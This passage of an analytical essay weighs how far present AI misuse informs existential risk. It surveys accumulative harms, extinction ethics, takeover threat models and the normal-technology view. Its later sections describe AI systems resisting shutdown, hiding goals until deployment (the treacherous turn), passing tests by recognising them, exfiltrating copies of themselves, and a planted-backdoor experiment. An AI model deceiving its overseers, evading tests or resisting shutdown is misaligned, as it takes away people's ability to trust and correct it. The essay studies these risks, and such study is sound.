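Better defences have the same effect as fewer attackers. If they stopped 99 attempts out of 100, 10,000 able people would be about as dangerous as 100, and the yearly risk would fall from 63% to 1%. Amodei wants filters on AI models, legislation, and better detection, vaccines and protective equipment. The filters add close to 5% to the cost of running some of Anthropic's models, and he fears competitors will drop theirs to save money. He also thinks attackers have the advantage in biology, because a disease spreads by itself while defenders have to organise treatment for huge numbers of people. Threats of punishment may add little protection against an attacker who is prepared to die.

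Nielsen accepts that societies usually deal with new dangers as they appear, and expects this to work well for AI in the short term. He doubts it would work if AI's abilities jumped suddenly. He cites Admiral William Leahy, a senior military adviser to President Truman, who told Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off, and said he was speaking as an expert in explosives.

If the argument from motive and ability is right, the most informative cases of present misuse are those in which AI let somebody do what they could not have done before. The lone activist's break-ins would then be more informative than another thousand romance scams. But the activist attacked computers, which takes no laboratory work. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025 suggested its models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several areas relevant to biological weapons.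 The Active Site trial, which used models from the same period, is evidence against a tripling of novices' success in laboratory work but can't rule out a doubling. So the gap between motive and ability has visibly narrowed in computer crime, but the published evidence that it has narrowed for amateurs in biology is much weaker.

### Harms that add up

A catastrophe built from many smaller harms would not require anyone to intend it. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes "decisive" risks, in which an abrupt, large-scale event ends humanity or ruins its prospects, from "accumulative" ones, in which a series of less severe disruptions gradually weakens society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh has a rogue superintelligence in mind when she writes about decisive risk, but a plague released by one person would be just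 as abrupt.

She illustrates the accumulative kind with a scenario set in 2040. By then, fake media have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals routinely break into household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each of these problems looks survivable. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents, a blackout that a healthier society might have survived. Already unstable markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of information riot, and governments are too busy at home to help each other. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

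The scenario is a thought experiment, so it shows how a collapse could happen, not how likely one is. Misuse by criminals and propagandists also causes only part of the damage in it, since automation can put people out of work without anyone misusing AI.

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, the Oxford philosopher Bales (2025) breaks a similar argument into three claims that people can dispute separately. The first is that AI will cause several kinds of harm. The second is that these harms will interact and do much more damage than the sum of their separate effects. The third is that the total damage will be large enough to cause or amount to an existential catastrophe. The harms Bales lists include four kinds of misuse (cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation and weapons) as well as accidents, unemployment and the concentration of wealth and power.

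The argument depends mostly on the second claim, which Bales supports by arguing that some harms reduce society's ability to deal with the others. Inequality can cause unrest and weaken the state. Constant emergencies use up money and attention, as Covid did in Britain, where hospitals had little spare capacity at its peaks. Rich people can buy protection from many of the harms, so they have less reason to address them. Disinformation makes it harder for everyone to agree on what is wrong. For example, a city could probably cope with a cyberattack on its hospitals or a campaign of lies about its health officials. If both happened during an epidemic, patients might be unable to get treatment and might not trust official advice to stay at home.

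A simple model shows why losing the capacity to repair damage can matter more than the number of attacks. Suppose that each year misuse adds 10 units of damage and society repairs a fifth of the existing damage, and that society collapses at 80 units. The damage levels off at 50 units, because a fifth of 50 is 10, so society could stay safe indefinitely. But if overstretched institutions start repairing only a tenth of the damage each year, the total rises towards 100 and passes 80 in the ninth year, even though the amount of misuse has not increased.

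Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argue more modestly that AI systems no more advanced than those of 2022 could be existential risk factors through their effects on power and on information. An existential risk factor makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or makes people less able to respond to one, without necessarily being a catastrophe itself. The standard example is a war between great powers, which might not end humanity but could push the countries involved to use nuclear or biological weapons, or to develop worse ones. An AI arms race could be a risk factor because it might make countries less willing to cooperate and more likely to fight. If Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen are right, present misuse could contribute to existential risk even if AI never becomes much more capable and the catastrophe itself is caused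 by nuclear weapons.

If a catastrophe would be one enormous crime, people can study today's crimes to estimate what it would be like. But if it would be the accumulated damage from many crimes, today's crimes are already part of it. For example, the hundredth gang to use a chatbot for fraud adds to the damage, even though we learn almost nothing new from it.

The problem of motive also mostly disappears. One of the dangers Bostrom describes comes from a great many people each doing slight damage for ordinary reasons, such as money or convenience, as happens with greenhouse gases. Many people in the record of misuse acted for reasons like these. A fraudster who would never start a plague can still help erode people's trust in one another.

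Accumulated misuse matters only if the damage lasts, and lists of incidents rarely show whether it does. Most of the propaganda campaigns that companies exposed reached few readers, so they probably did little lasting harm. The surveillance platform in Mali is a better example of lasting harm, since it remained after its builder's account with Anthropic ended. Studying how long hospitals take to recover from cyberattacks, or whether trust returns after a hoax, would test the accumulative view better than another count of banned accounts.

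Bales wants to explore how things could go badly wrong, so he deliberately leaves out much of the evidence on the other side, such as the possibility that AI will help defenders more than attackers or that a bad accident will lead to careful regulation. He claims only that a polycrisis is plausible enough to investigate, not that it is more likely than not. That is fair for a study of a possible danger, but it means his paper can't show whether the damage is currently growing faster than societies can repair it.

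### Whether anyone would survive

People have killed each other in enormous numbers, but there have always been survivors. Both versions of the argument might therefore support a risk of catastrophe but not of extinction. A weapon that killed 99.9% of the world's 8 billion people would still leave about 8 million alive. To kill everyone, it would also have to reach people on remote islands, in submarines and in polar research stations.

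The people who make these arguments mostly accept that such a catastrophe need not be existential. Bostrom counts an event as the devastation of civilisation if it kills 15% of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people, or halves the world economy for more than a decade. He gives a separate name to the version of his hypothesis that involves existential catastrophe. In the worse version of his easy-nukes scenario, the killing may stop once society has collapsed too far for anyone to build a bomb. Nielsen says that much of his discussion concerns events that would "only" kill hundreds of millions or billions, and that easy nuclear weapons would not be an existential risk by themselves. But he argues that the survivors would be very vulnerable to war and to the loss of the infrastructure they depended on.

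Kasirzadeh recognises that the same problem arises for accumulation, since humanity has survived the collapse of earlier civilisations. She answers that the modern world is far more tightly connected, so a failure in one place can quickly spread everywhere, and cites Covid as an example. Covid supports her claim that failures now spread quickly. But the world recovered from it, and the same connections helped distribute vaccines, so it is weak evidence that the world could not recover from such a failure.

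Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, rates several kinds of disaster by how plausible they are and how likely they would be to end in existential catastrophe. Gradual decay scores high for plausibility but moderate to low for severity, because Martin sees no obvious path from decay to existential catastrophe except the spread of dangerous weapons, which is again the case of the single enormous crime. War scores worst overall, since it has clear routes to massive destruction. The scores are based on intuition, not data, but Martin was looking for ways misuse could be existential, which makes the severity score for decay more telling.

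Some weapons might leave no survivors. Amodei's most extreme example is mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in all existing life. If scientists created such organisms, other life might be unable to digest them, and in the worst case they could crowd out all life on Earth. In 2024 a group of prominent scientists warned against the research and judged that mirror bacteria could plausibly exist within one to a few decades. The record of AI misuse provides no evidence about whether mirror organisms are possible or how far they would spread. An argument for extinction through mirror life therefore depends on biology, and present misuse is relevant only as evidence that somebody might obtain the means to create it.

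Humanity could also lose its prospects permanently without many people dying. Amodei says he is probably much more worried about powerful groups using AI to seize or keep control than about loners using it to kill. Dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. A dictator with AI systems to watch the population and operate the weapons might never face such refusals, and a regime that spread across the world might never fall. Bales also lists an extreme concentration of power as one route to existential catastrophe.

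If that is the most likely way for misuse to become existential, the cases of state surveillance deserve more attention than the more frightening ones in biology. They already involve governments with the motive, and AI is making surveillance cheaper for them. But cheaper surveillance in many separate countries falls far short of a single regime that nobody can ever remove. Martin rates the plausibility of a stable, expanding totalitarian state as low, and thinks a modest increase in authoritarianism is more likely. That would be terrible for the people living under it, but people have overthrown authoritarian governments before.

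## The view that existential risk differs in kind

A worldwide dictatorship or an engineered plague would still be something that people did to other people. Some writers think the gravest danger from AI is of a different kind, so that even a very long list of frauds and break-ins tells us about the wrong thing. But "different in kind" can mean at least five things, and people often argue for one of them and then draw a conclusion that needs another. Extinction may be a special sort of loss. The attacker may be a machine without human weaknesses. Dangerous abilities may appear suddenly as systems grow. Safeguards may have to work the first time anyone really needs them. Or capable systems may hide the behaviour that would have given them away. (Statisticians mean something else again, that the largest events don't follow the pattern of the smaller ones.)

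### A different kind of loss

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the war with survivors, but he thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

With today's population of about 8 billion, the war with survivors would kill 7.92 billion people, and the war that kills everyone would kill 80 million more. Those extra deaths add only about 1% to the toll, but Parfit also counted the future. Civilisation is a few thousand years old and the Earth should remain habitable for at least another billion years, so extinction could cut off nearly all of human history. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) cites a conservative estimate by Bostrom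 of at least 10 million billion future lives, which is over a million for every person now alive. Parfit added that people can agree with him without adding up happiness, since someone who cares most about science, art and justice could regret that the greatest achievements would never come.

Schubert and colleagues asked members of the public to make a version of the comparison, with 80% dead instead of 99%. Among British participants who ranked the outcomes in the expected order, only 23% thought the gap between the two catastrophes was the bigger. The share was 50% among those who read a reminder about the long-term consequences, and 77% among those who read that the survivors' descendants would have a long and wonderful future. The American figures were lower but followed the same pattern. Most people don't hold Parfit's view at first, but many accept it once they think about the future.

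People may still not treat extinction as the most urgent problem. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026), the typical American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but participants generally wanted a chance of about 30% before they would make prevention society's highest priority. Some philosophers reject Parfit's starting point. *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* (Roberts, 2025) describes antinatalism, the position that extinction would be better than survival even if everyone born later would have been happy.

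Parfit compares two nuclear wars that differ only in whether anyone survives, so a person can accept everything he wrote about the loss and still expect extinction to come from an ordinary human crime. His argument also doesn't change any likelihood ratio, because how bad an event would be has no bearing on how probable an observation is. It does change which facts are worth knowing. For anyone who agrees with him, it matters enormously whether a disaster would leave survivors, and the record of AI misuse contains almost no information about that.

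### A different kind of attacker

Human attackers have limited skill and time, they need food and air, and the police can arrest them. A superhuman AI system might have none of these weaknesses. In *The Problem* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, points out that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and that developers can sometimes make a system more powerful just by connecting more chips. Even without a survival instinct or any hatred of humans, a system pursuing almost any goal would also have a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it could not pursue the goal afterwards. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at over 90% unless governments intervene aggressively.

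An AI system also has some disadvantages compared with human attackers. It doesn't need air, but it does need electricity, chips and somebody to repair the power lines. If it killed everyone before machines could do that work, it would soon stop running. A system that planned ahead would therefore have to be able to run an economy without people before getting rid of them.

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) questions whether AI systems would pursue goals so relentlessly. A perfect maximiser, which always does whatever best serves its goal, would seek control of anything that might help. Grace imagines a thermostat that buys research, influences the local culture and builds a mining empire, all to keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. But Grace argues that many useful systems could be much more like an ordinary thermostat. They might run a supermarket profitably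 without looking for strange new ways to do so. Customers might prefer such systems, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways.

Grace also doubts that small errors in an AI system's values would be fatal. People's values already differ, and most of us don't consider it a catastrophe when someone else's values shape the future. Programs that learn from photographs to generate human faces rarely leave out the nose, so a system that learned human values equally well might not leave out anything essential. She makes an exception for a system that understood its situation and only pretended to share its trainers' values, because its real goals could be almost anything.

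On relentlessness, MIRI argues that long projects in a messy world keep running into obstacles, so any system that can finish them must be good at getting round obstacles, including human ones. Companies want such systems because they are useful. In one version of her objection, Grace suggested that demand might remain mostly for programs that turn a request into a text or a picture, but by 2026 both criminals and ordinary customers were running agents. Her main point still holds, because an agent can be persistent without being anything like a maximiser.

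The attacker's identity also affects the defences. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. If the user is the adversary, the developer tries to keep dangerous abilities out of the user's reach by training the model to refuse, watching for suspicious requests and guarding the model against theft. If the AI system is the adversary, the developer has to give it the right aims and limit the damage it could do if that fails, much as a bank guards against dishonest employees. Both kinds of defence include monitoring and access controls. A single incident could require both, for example if a misaligned system got a criminal to help it smuggle out a copy of itself.

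Misuse by definition involves human attackers, so the record of it can hardly show what goals an AI system would pursue. The 2026 incidents in which AI systems attacked without orders are more direct evidence of that. The misuse record is more useful for learning how a system might pursue its goals. A rogue system would probably have to break into computers, obtain money and persuade people to help, and criminals already use AI for all three. We can learn something from the lone activist's break-ins, for example, about how well organisations would withstand an agent that nobody was directing.

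### Abilities that appear suddenly

In his 1972 essay "More Is Different", the physicist Philip Anderson argued that a change in quantity can produce something qualitatively new. A little uranium does nothing special, but enough of it packed closely together starts a nuclear reaction. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt applied the idea to machine learning in his essay series *More Is Different for AI* (2022). In one experiment he cites, researchers trained neural networks on mathematical puzzles. After 1,000 training steps, the networks solved every puzzle they had practised on and almost no new ones. Anyone who stopped watching at 50,000 steps would have concluded that the networks could only memorise. At around 100,000 steps, they suddenly began to improve on new puzzles, and by a million they solved nearly all of them.

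Steinhardt expects some important failures to be absent from all existing systems, and thinks they might arrive too quickly for people to wait until they appear before responding. If he is right, the absence of a danger today is weak evidence that it will stay absent. Such changes are not always sudden, though. Larger populations gradually transformed societies by allowing people to specialise instead of all farming or hunting.

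The series also claims that findings from current systems often generalize surprisingly far to later ones. In 2013, researchers discovered that tiny, deliberate changes to an image could make a neural network misread it. As far as Steinhardt knew in 2022, every network since then had the same weakness, despite large changes in how engineers built them. In an older example, molecular biologists made some of their founding discoveries by studying bacteria and the viruses that infect them, and most of the essential findings also applied to humans, who have about 30 trillion cells. But those biologists could check their findings in humans, while AI researchers have no superintelligent system in which to check theirs.

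Shah and colleagues rely on a stronger assumption, which they call approximate continuity, that general abilities will improve fairly smoothly and predictably as developers add computing power, data and research effort. The assumption allows for surprises if they are rare, narrow and not too large. If a model suddenly became excellent at one part of a complicated attack, for instance, its weakness at the other parts would probably still hold it back.

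Shah and colleagues support the assumption partly by pointing out that large jumps have been rare in technologies that many people were trying to improve. Overall scores on broad tests of AI have also been fairly predictable. When one researcher extrapolated to models trained with ten times as much computing power, the predictions were off by up to 20 percentage points. Individual tasks are harder to predict, but Shah and colleagues found only a few on which models went straight from guessing to more than 90% correct. In the two cases they describe, the better model had used roughly ten times as much computing power or more. This is decent evidence against an enormous leap in everything at once, but it is less reassuring about particular dangers, because an error of 20 points could separate a model that usually fails at something from one that usually succeeds.

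Some apparent jumps come from the way researchers score performance. Suppose a system passes a task only if it gets all 20 steps right. If it has probability *p* of getting each step right, independently of the others, its chance of passing is *p*²⁰.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of finishing the task |
|---|---|
| 50% | about one in a million |
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
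| 99% | 82% |

A developer who measured each step would see steady progress, while one who recorded only finished tasks would see almost none for a long time and then rapid success. The smooth measure is useful for forecasting, but the victim of an attack cares whether the whole attack works. Shah and colleagues admit that the abrupt measure is often the one that matters, and that researchers may think of the smooth one only after a surprise.

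They also identify a gap in their own case that is directly relevant to misuse. People keep finding better ways to use existing models, some of them cheap. If somebody outside the company found one that greatly improved a model already on sale, users everywhere would gain abilities that had never been tested for safety.

Approximate continuity doesn't guarantee gradual progress in calendar time either. If AI systems took over AI research, progress could be smooth relative to the research effort and still look like a jump to everyone else. For example, if research effort normally doubles every six months and automation makes it double ten times as fast, it would double about every 18 days, or five times during a three-month safety test.

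With a fixed supply of chips, automated research would keep accelerating if each doubling of research effort more than doubled the efficiency of AI software. Shah and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.83 doublings for computer chess, which is too low, and estimates for other areas of software that have a median above one but are too uncertain to settle the matter. They conclude that runaway growth is plausible. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that people who expect self-improving systems to far surpass humans have not adequately supported their assumptions about growth. The estimates that Shah and colleagues cite use data from before AI systems did much of the research, so they are unreliable evidence for either view.

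### No second attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that the usual engineering method of building something, watching it fail and fixing it won't work for superintelligence. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, divides AI development into the period before any system can kill everyone and the period after. Developers can test safely in the first period, but the method they find then for making systems safe has to work in the second. Yudkowsky had written more bluntly in *AGI Ruin* that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal".

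Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem of predicting how an AI system would behave if it could seize power to the problem of choosing a dictator. A town could make a man named Bob its mock dictator to see whether he abuses his power. But Bob knows that the townspeople are watching and can still throw him out, so his good behaviour is poor evidence of what he would do with an army. Developers could try to trick an AI system into thinking it had a chance to seize power, but Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system weak enough to fall for the trick isn't the one they are worried about.

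A long run of successful tests doesn't reassure people who hold this view either. Newton's laws made accurate predictions in a huge range of experiments, yet they fail at speeds close to that of light. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit.

Boaz Barak, who works on making AI systems safe, replied in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) that he doesn't expect a sharp line between before and after. He expects many generations of Bob. An early one would do the work of an intern, a later one would manage a team, and eventually one might run a real town and then a province. The book's scenario requires all of them to seem perfectly helpful until one could rule the world. Barak thinks we would almost certainly see failures along the way, and that they would grow in size. He accepts that people might explain these failures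 away and end up in a very bad place, but writes that we would then have "had many shots and missed them all".

One commenter on Barak's post replied that gradual change doesn't remove the problem, because at some point people go from learning from their failures to dying of them. They could both be right. If a river behind a flood wall rises by a centimetre an hour, engineers can use a gauge to predict when it will reach the top, which fits Barak's argument. But the town stays dry until then, so nobody has tried the emergency pumps in a real flood, and that is the kind of problem the commenter has in mind.

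Untested safeguards may still work. Suppose that 20 things change between the last safe system and the first dangerous one, and that each could independently defeat the safeguards. The safeguards have an 82% chance of holding if each change has a 1% chance of defeating them, but only a 12% chance if each has a 10% chance. Yudkowsky and Soares give good reasons to think there is a gap between the two systems, but not enough to establish which figure is closer to the truth. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* makes a similar objection, accepting that an AI takeover is plausible but not that it is more than 98% likely. Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book calls its central thesis unproven, partly because it is an open question how hard alignment is. Even an 18% chance that the safeguards fail would be appalling if failure meant extinction, so giving up near-certainty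 makes less difference to policy than one might expect.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes a more basic objection, that the case can't be tested at all. But when Barak had asked what evidence from current systems would change his opponents' expectations, one commenter answered that it would take either models that almost never failed safety tests, lied in their written reasoning or deleted a user's code, or a complete human understanding of GPT-2 Small, a very simple language model by current standards. The commenter added that even this probably wouldn't change their overall view. So present evidence can change the expectations of at least some people who hold this position, but perhaps not by much.

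Companies defending against today's misuse can usually try again when a defence fails. When Anthropic closed the accounts of a service that had relayed biology requests, the operator came back within days, and the company could try again. But a plague released by one person could rule out a second attempt, just as a rogue AI system could. Shah and colleagues apply the same reasoning to all severe harms, because nobody can wait to see one happen before deciding how to prevent it. The chance to try again therefore depends on the size of the disaster, not on whether misuse or loss of control caused it.

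### Systems that hide their intentions

A capable AI system might try to fool its testers. *Deceptive Alignment* describes a system whose goals differ from the ones its trainers intended. If it revealed its goals during training, the trainers would change it, so it behaves well until they can no longer change it. Bostrom calls the moment when such a system stops cooperating a "treacherous turn".

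Good behaviour is weaker evidence of safety if a dangerous system might be hiding its goals. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system has dangerous goals, and that a safe system passes a certain test 99% of the time. If a dangerous system would pass only 20% of the time, a pass lowers that chance from 10% to about 2%. If a dangerous system would recognise the test and pass as often as a safe one, the chance stays at 10%. If half of all dangerous systems can hide in this way, a pass lowers the chance to about 6%, but more than four-fifths of the dangerous systems that pass will be ones that can hide. Developers who kept discarding the systems that failed would therefore be selecting for concealment.

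Training can cause a similar problem. Shah and colleagues warn that if developers use a monitor's alarms to train a system, the system may learn to hide its bad behaviour instead of giving it up.

A failed test keeps most of its value as evidence. In the mixed case, a failure would raise the estimated risk from 10% to about 82%. Bad behaviour by a capable system can therefore be strong evidence of danger even when good behaviour is weak evidence of safety.

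An AI system waiting for an opportunity might do nothing wrong for years, so there would be nothing to report. Human criminals also hide, and Anthropic's cases include only the ones it caught, but fraud leaves victims who may complain, and a thief has to steal something to profit.

Barak finds this scenario hard to believe because the system would have to hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at ordinary work. Even a system that escaped detection 99 times out of 100 would have only a 37% chance of getting through 100 independent checks. This calculation is weak because it assumes the checks are independent, and a system that had learned to recognise one test might recognise most of them. Barak also thinks it unlikely that one generation of systems would care only about taking over the world, identify with its successors and wait for one of them to act. Wheaton goes further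 in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, putting the chance of deceptive alignment in AI powerful enough to transform society below 1%, unless something unusual makes it more likely.

Weaker systems have shown some of the necessary skills. MIRI cites a January 2024 experiment in which Anthropic researchers gave a model secret instructions during training. The model hid them during evaluations and tried, rather incompetently, to work out when to lie so that the company would release it. Because the researchers had planted the instructions, the experiment is evidence that a model can conceal a goal, but not that models acquire such goals by themselves. MIRI also worries that early attempts at deception will be so clumsy that people will dismiss the danger. In *ML Systems Will Have Weird Failure Modes*, Steinhardt says he usually starts out sceptical of thought experiments like this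 one, but loses some of his doubts when he remembers how often new behaviour has emerged in larger systems.

How much we could learn in advance depends partly on whether AI systems become able to hide before they become able to take over, and nobody knows which ability will come first. One commenter on Barak's post described the worst case, in which systems can hide reliably long before they can take over. Researchers could then catch and study only the clumsy systems, which might differ in important ways from the ones that mattered. We would be much more likely to get a warning if systems could do serious damage before they could hide reliably.

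### Learning from present systems

A future system could differ from present ones in any of these ways and still have a lot in common with them. For example, it might have inhuman aims but still need to get past the same passwords, filters and bank staff.

Even someone who thinks rogue AI is the main danger can use the record of human misuse to rule out bad defences, but not to prove that a defence is good, because failures against today's attackers are a better guide to the future than successes. An expert burglar can almost certainly open any lock that an amateur can, and may also open locks that the amateur can't. The operator who relayed biology requests quickly returned, which is good evidence that closing accounts would not contain a much more capable adversary. The criminal who tried to reach an unreleased Claude model failed, which is reassuring about people with similar skills but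 is poor evidence about a superhuman system inside the company's own network.

If progress is approximately continuous, developers may also be able to predict roughly when models will become capable of a particular attack, and prepare for it. Shah and colleagues suggest improving misuse detection as models get better at hacking, and strengthening isolated test environments before models can copy themselves out. Developers could also check whether the safeguards for one generation still work on the next, and correct their mistakes while the systems are still weak enough to control. Releasing models in stages would help, because users often discover abilities that the developer missed.

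Developers could still be unprepared for a gradual rise in ability. They might track the wrong measure, or research might speed up until they had only a few weeks' warning where they would once have had a year. Shah and colleagues also describe an "evidence dilemma", in which developers have to start work on defences before they have clear evidence of the abilities that would make them necessary, because by the time the evidence is convincing, it may be too late to start.

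Their plan is also limited to AI that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It leaves for future work the new risks of superintelligence, which worries Yudkowsky and Soares most. Shah and colleagues argue that, if progress is continuous, they can plan for the next few increases in scale and deal with more powerful systems later. This is sensible if developers finish each plan before they build the systems it covers, but competition gives them a reason not to wait.

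## The view that present misuse is itself the risk to prepare for

Some researchers think protecting hospitals from the attackers they face now should come before preparing for a future superintelligence, since money and political effort spent on one can't also go to the other. They accept that AI is dangerous when criminals, spies and governments use it, but doubt that an uncontrollable machine is likely enough to base policy on. They think the record of misuse is mainly useful for showing which defences are missing.

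### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, wrote the best-known version of this view. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but stayed under human control. They expect AI's effects to take decades too, because a new ability has little effect until companies build products around it and organisations learn to use them. They leave out military AI, which they think needs a separate analysis.

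People who hold this view accept that AI systems may keep getting more capable indefinitely, but they doubt that capability has to turn into power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. Even a very capable system can do only limited damage if it can open just the files its task requires and people can reverse whatever it does. Those who fear superintelligence mostly expect such limits to fail, so they concentrate on giving the system the right aims.

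### Defences where attacks land

AI companies train their models to refuse harmful requests. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that refusals can't be the main defence, because whether a request is harmful often depends on facts the model doesn't have. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether the customer wants to sell shoes or trick an accountant into giving away a password, so the model risks either turning away the shoe shop or helping the swindler. Giving the model more information about each customer would reduce these errors, but it would also mean holding a great deal of private data that somebody could steal.

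People who hold this view would rather put defences at the points attackers target. A mail filter can catch a scammer's message, a browser can block his fake website, and a trained accountant may not fall for the scam. None of these defences depends on whether a model wrote the email. Most of them already exist and need strengthening, and AI can help with that, for instance by finding flaws in a company's software before attackers do.

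Anthropic had difficulty judging what its biology users were working towards, which supports the argument. But a company can watch a customer's account for weeks, so it has some of the context that a model handling a single request lacks.

Surveillance is a harder case for the argument. The accountant's employer wants to stop the swindler, but when a government monitors its own country's phone networks, the attacker is also in charge of those networks. Citizens can't install a filter against their own intelligence service, though they can encrypt their messages or, if the courts are independent, go to court.

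### The cost of concentrating control

Governments could also try to limit who has powerful AI, through licences, export controls on chips or bans on freely downloadable models. Narayanan and Kapoor call this nonproliferation and think it would make things worse. Many organisations already know how to build capable models, and the cost keeps falling, so enforcement would have to become more and more intrusive. If it failed, because of a stolen model or a cheaper training method, nobody would be ready. Relying on a few approved models would also mean that one weakness could affect everyone who used them, much as worms could spread across Windows computers in the 2000s. And the few companies and governments in control would have more power, which they could abuse.

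Some policies help whether or not superintelligence is coming, such as protecting whistleblowers and requiring companies to report incidents. Others could help in one case and do harm in the other. Freely available models help defenders and limit the power of big companies, but releasing one would be a disaster if it turned out to be an uncontrollable superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor would cautiously promote open models for now and be ready to change course.

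*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a later essay for the same institute, develops the argument. Restrictions on nuclear weapons are at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and the essay estimates that freely available models are only months behind the best ones. It also points out that the US government once tried to restrict encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. After the government backed down, encryption made online banking possible.

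The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the fast-progress scenario *AI 2027*, disputes the idea that spreading AI widely makes society more resilient. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, it asks whether a government could more easily tighten sanctions on terrorists in a world with a few large banks or one with thousands of cryptocurrencies. It also says that most real proposals for regulating AI restrict large companies or rely on international treaties, and that many exempt open-source projects.

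A few months' delay is worth more than Narayanan and Kapoor's argument suggests if defenders use the time. They partly concede this, since they think testing models before release could give defenders longer to prepare. They also admit that resilience is hard to organise. A president can restrict a handful of companies by decree, but making hospitals, schools and power grids safer takes legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies. They describe the US government's record on this as underwhelming.

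### Whether extinction should be a priority

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in Noema magazine, the neuroscientist and computer scientist Blake Richards, Google vice president Blaise Agüera y Arcas and two co-authors object to the 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They accept that a superintelligence could conceivably kill everyone, and they want some research on that risk to continue. But because governments can pass only so many laws a year, they would rather see the effort go into surveillance, disinformation, military misuse and the effects on workers.

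Richards and colleagues note that one species wipes out another by competing for resources, hunting it, or changing the environment. AI systems can't currently do any of these to us, and they would need us until somebody had automated mining, shipping, power plants and chip factories. They think people could see the danger growing at each of these steps and intervene.

The checkpoints are useful to watch, but they matter only for a system that needs to keep running after its victims die. A person who released a plague with AI's help wouldn't need an automated chip factory. A checkpoint also protects people only if somebody is willing to stop there, and a company that had just automated its factory would have good commercial reasons to continue.

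Richards and colleagues compare the case for prioritising extinction risk to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal damnation is reason enough to believe in God. They rightly reject the reasoning that if extinction is infinitely bad, any chance of it outweighs everything else. But the case doesn't require treating extinction as infinitely bad. A 1% chance of killing 8 billion people is an expected loss of 80 million lives, while a one-in-a-billion chance is an expected loss of eight. The strength of the case therefore depends almost entirely on the probability, which they describe only as extremely low. They also compare AI to an asteroid strike, which governments spend little on preventing. But astronomers can estimate the chance of a strike by counting asteroids and craters, and nobody has a similar record for superintelligence.

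The AI Futures Project replies that present harms already get most of the attention. It estimates that major AI conferences feature at least ten times as much research on problems such as bias and fairness as on catastrophic misalignment.

### Setting aside "speculative" risks

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was already on a course that would either hit or miss, and further measurements settled which. They say nuclear war is different because much of the uncertainty is about events that nobody can foresee, so more research wouldn't remove it. They also think policymakers shouldn't rely on estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, because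 forecasters have neither similar past events nor a precise model to base them on.

The AI Futures Project replies that nuclear war isn't so different. A quarter of forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of one before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. A fact hidden from most people, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan soon, could change those estimates drastically. The group adds that Narayanan and Kapoor worry about AI eroding social trust, although nobody has a precise model of that either.

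The AI Futures Project also argues that speculative risks can deserve urgent action. In early March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps in the Covid debate. One extrapolated the growth in cases and expected a pandemic. The other thought the world rarely changes that quickly and distrusted the mathematics, much as many forecasters now distrust long arguments about AI. By the time the second camp had proof, it was too late to prepare. The group thinks the mistake was to treat uncertainty about a danger as evidence of safety.

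Simple arithmetic supports the group on decisions that can't wait. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a danger is real and, if it is, a 50% chance that it causes a disaster. The overall chance of disaster is 5%, which justifies buying protection today as much as an ordinary 5% risk does. But the distinction matters when deciding what to do next. If research could show that the danger isn't real, it may be sensible to fund the research before paying for expensive protection, as long as the answer will come in time. Astronomers had seven years before YR4 could hit, but nobody knows when dangerous AI might arrive.

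Covid is also a convenient example, because everyone knows how it turned out. The AI Futures Project itself mentions the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet, when nothing happened. Narayanan and Kapoor want more research funding, better monitoring and early warning systems, and they never say that governments should ignore speculative risks. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that it is inferring their advice.

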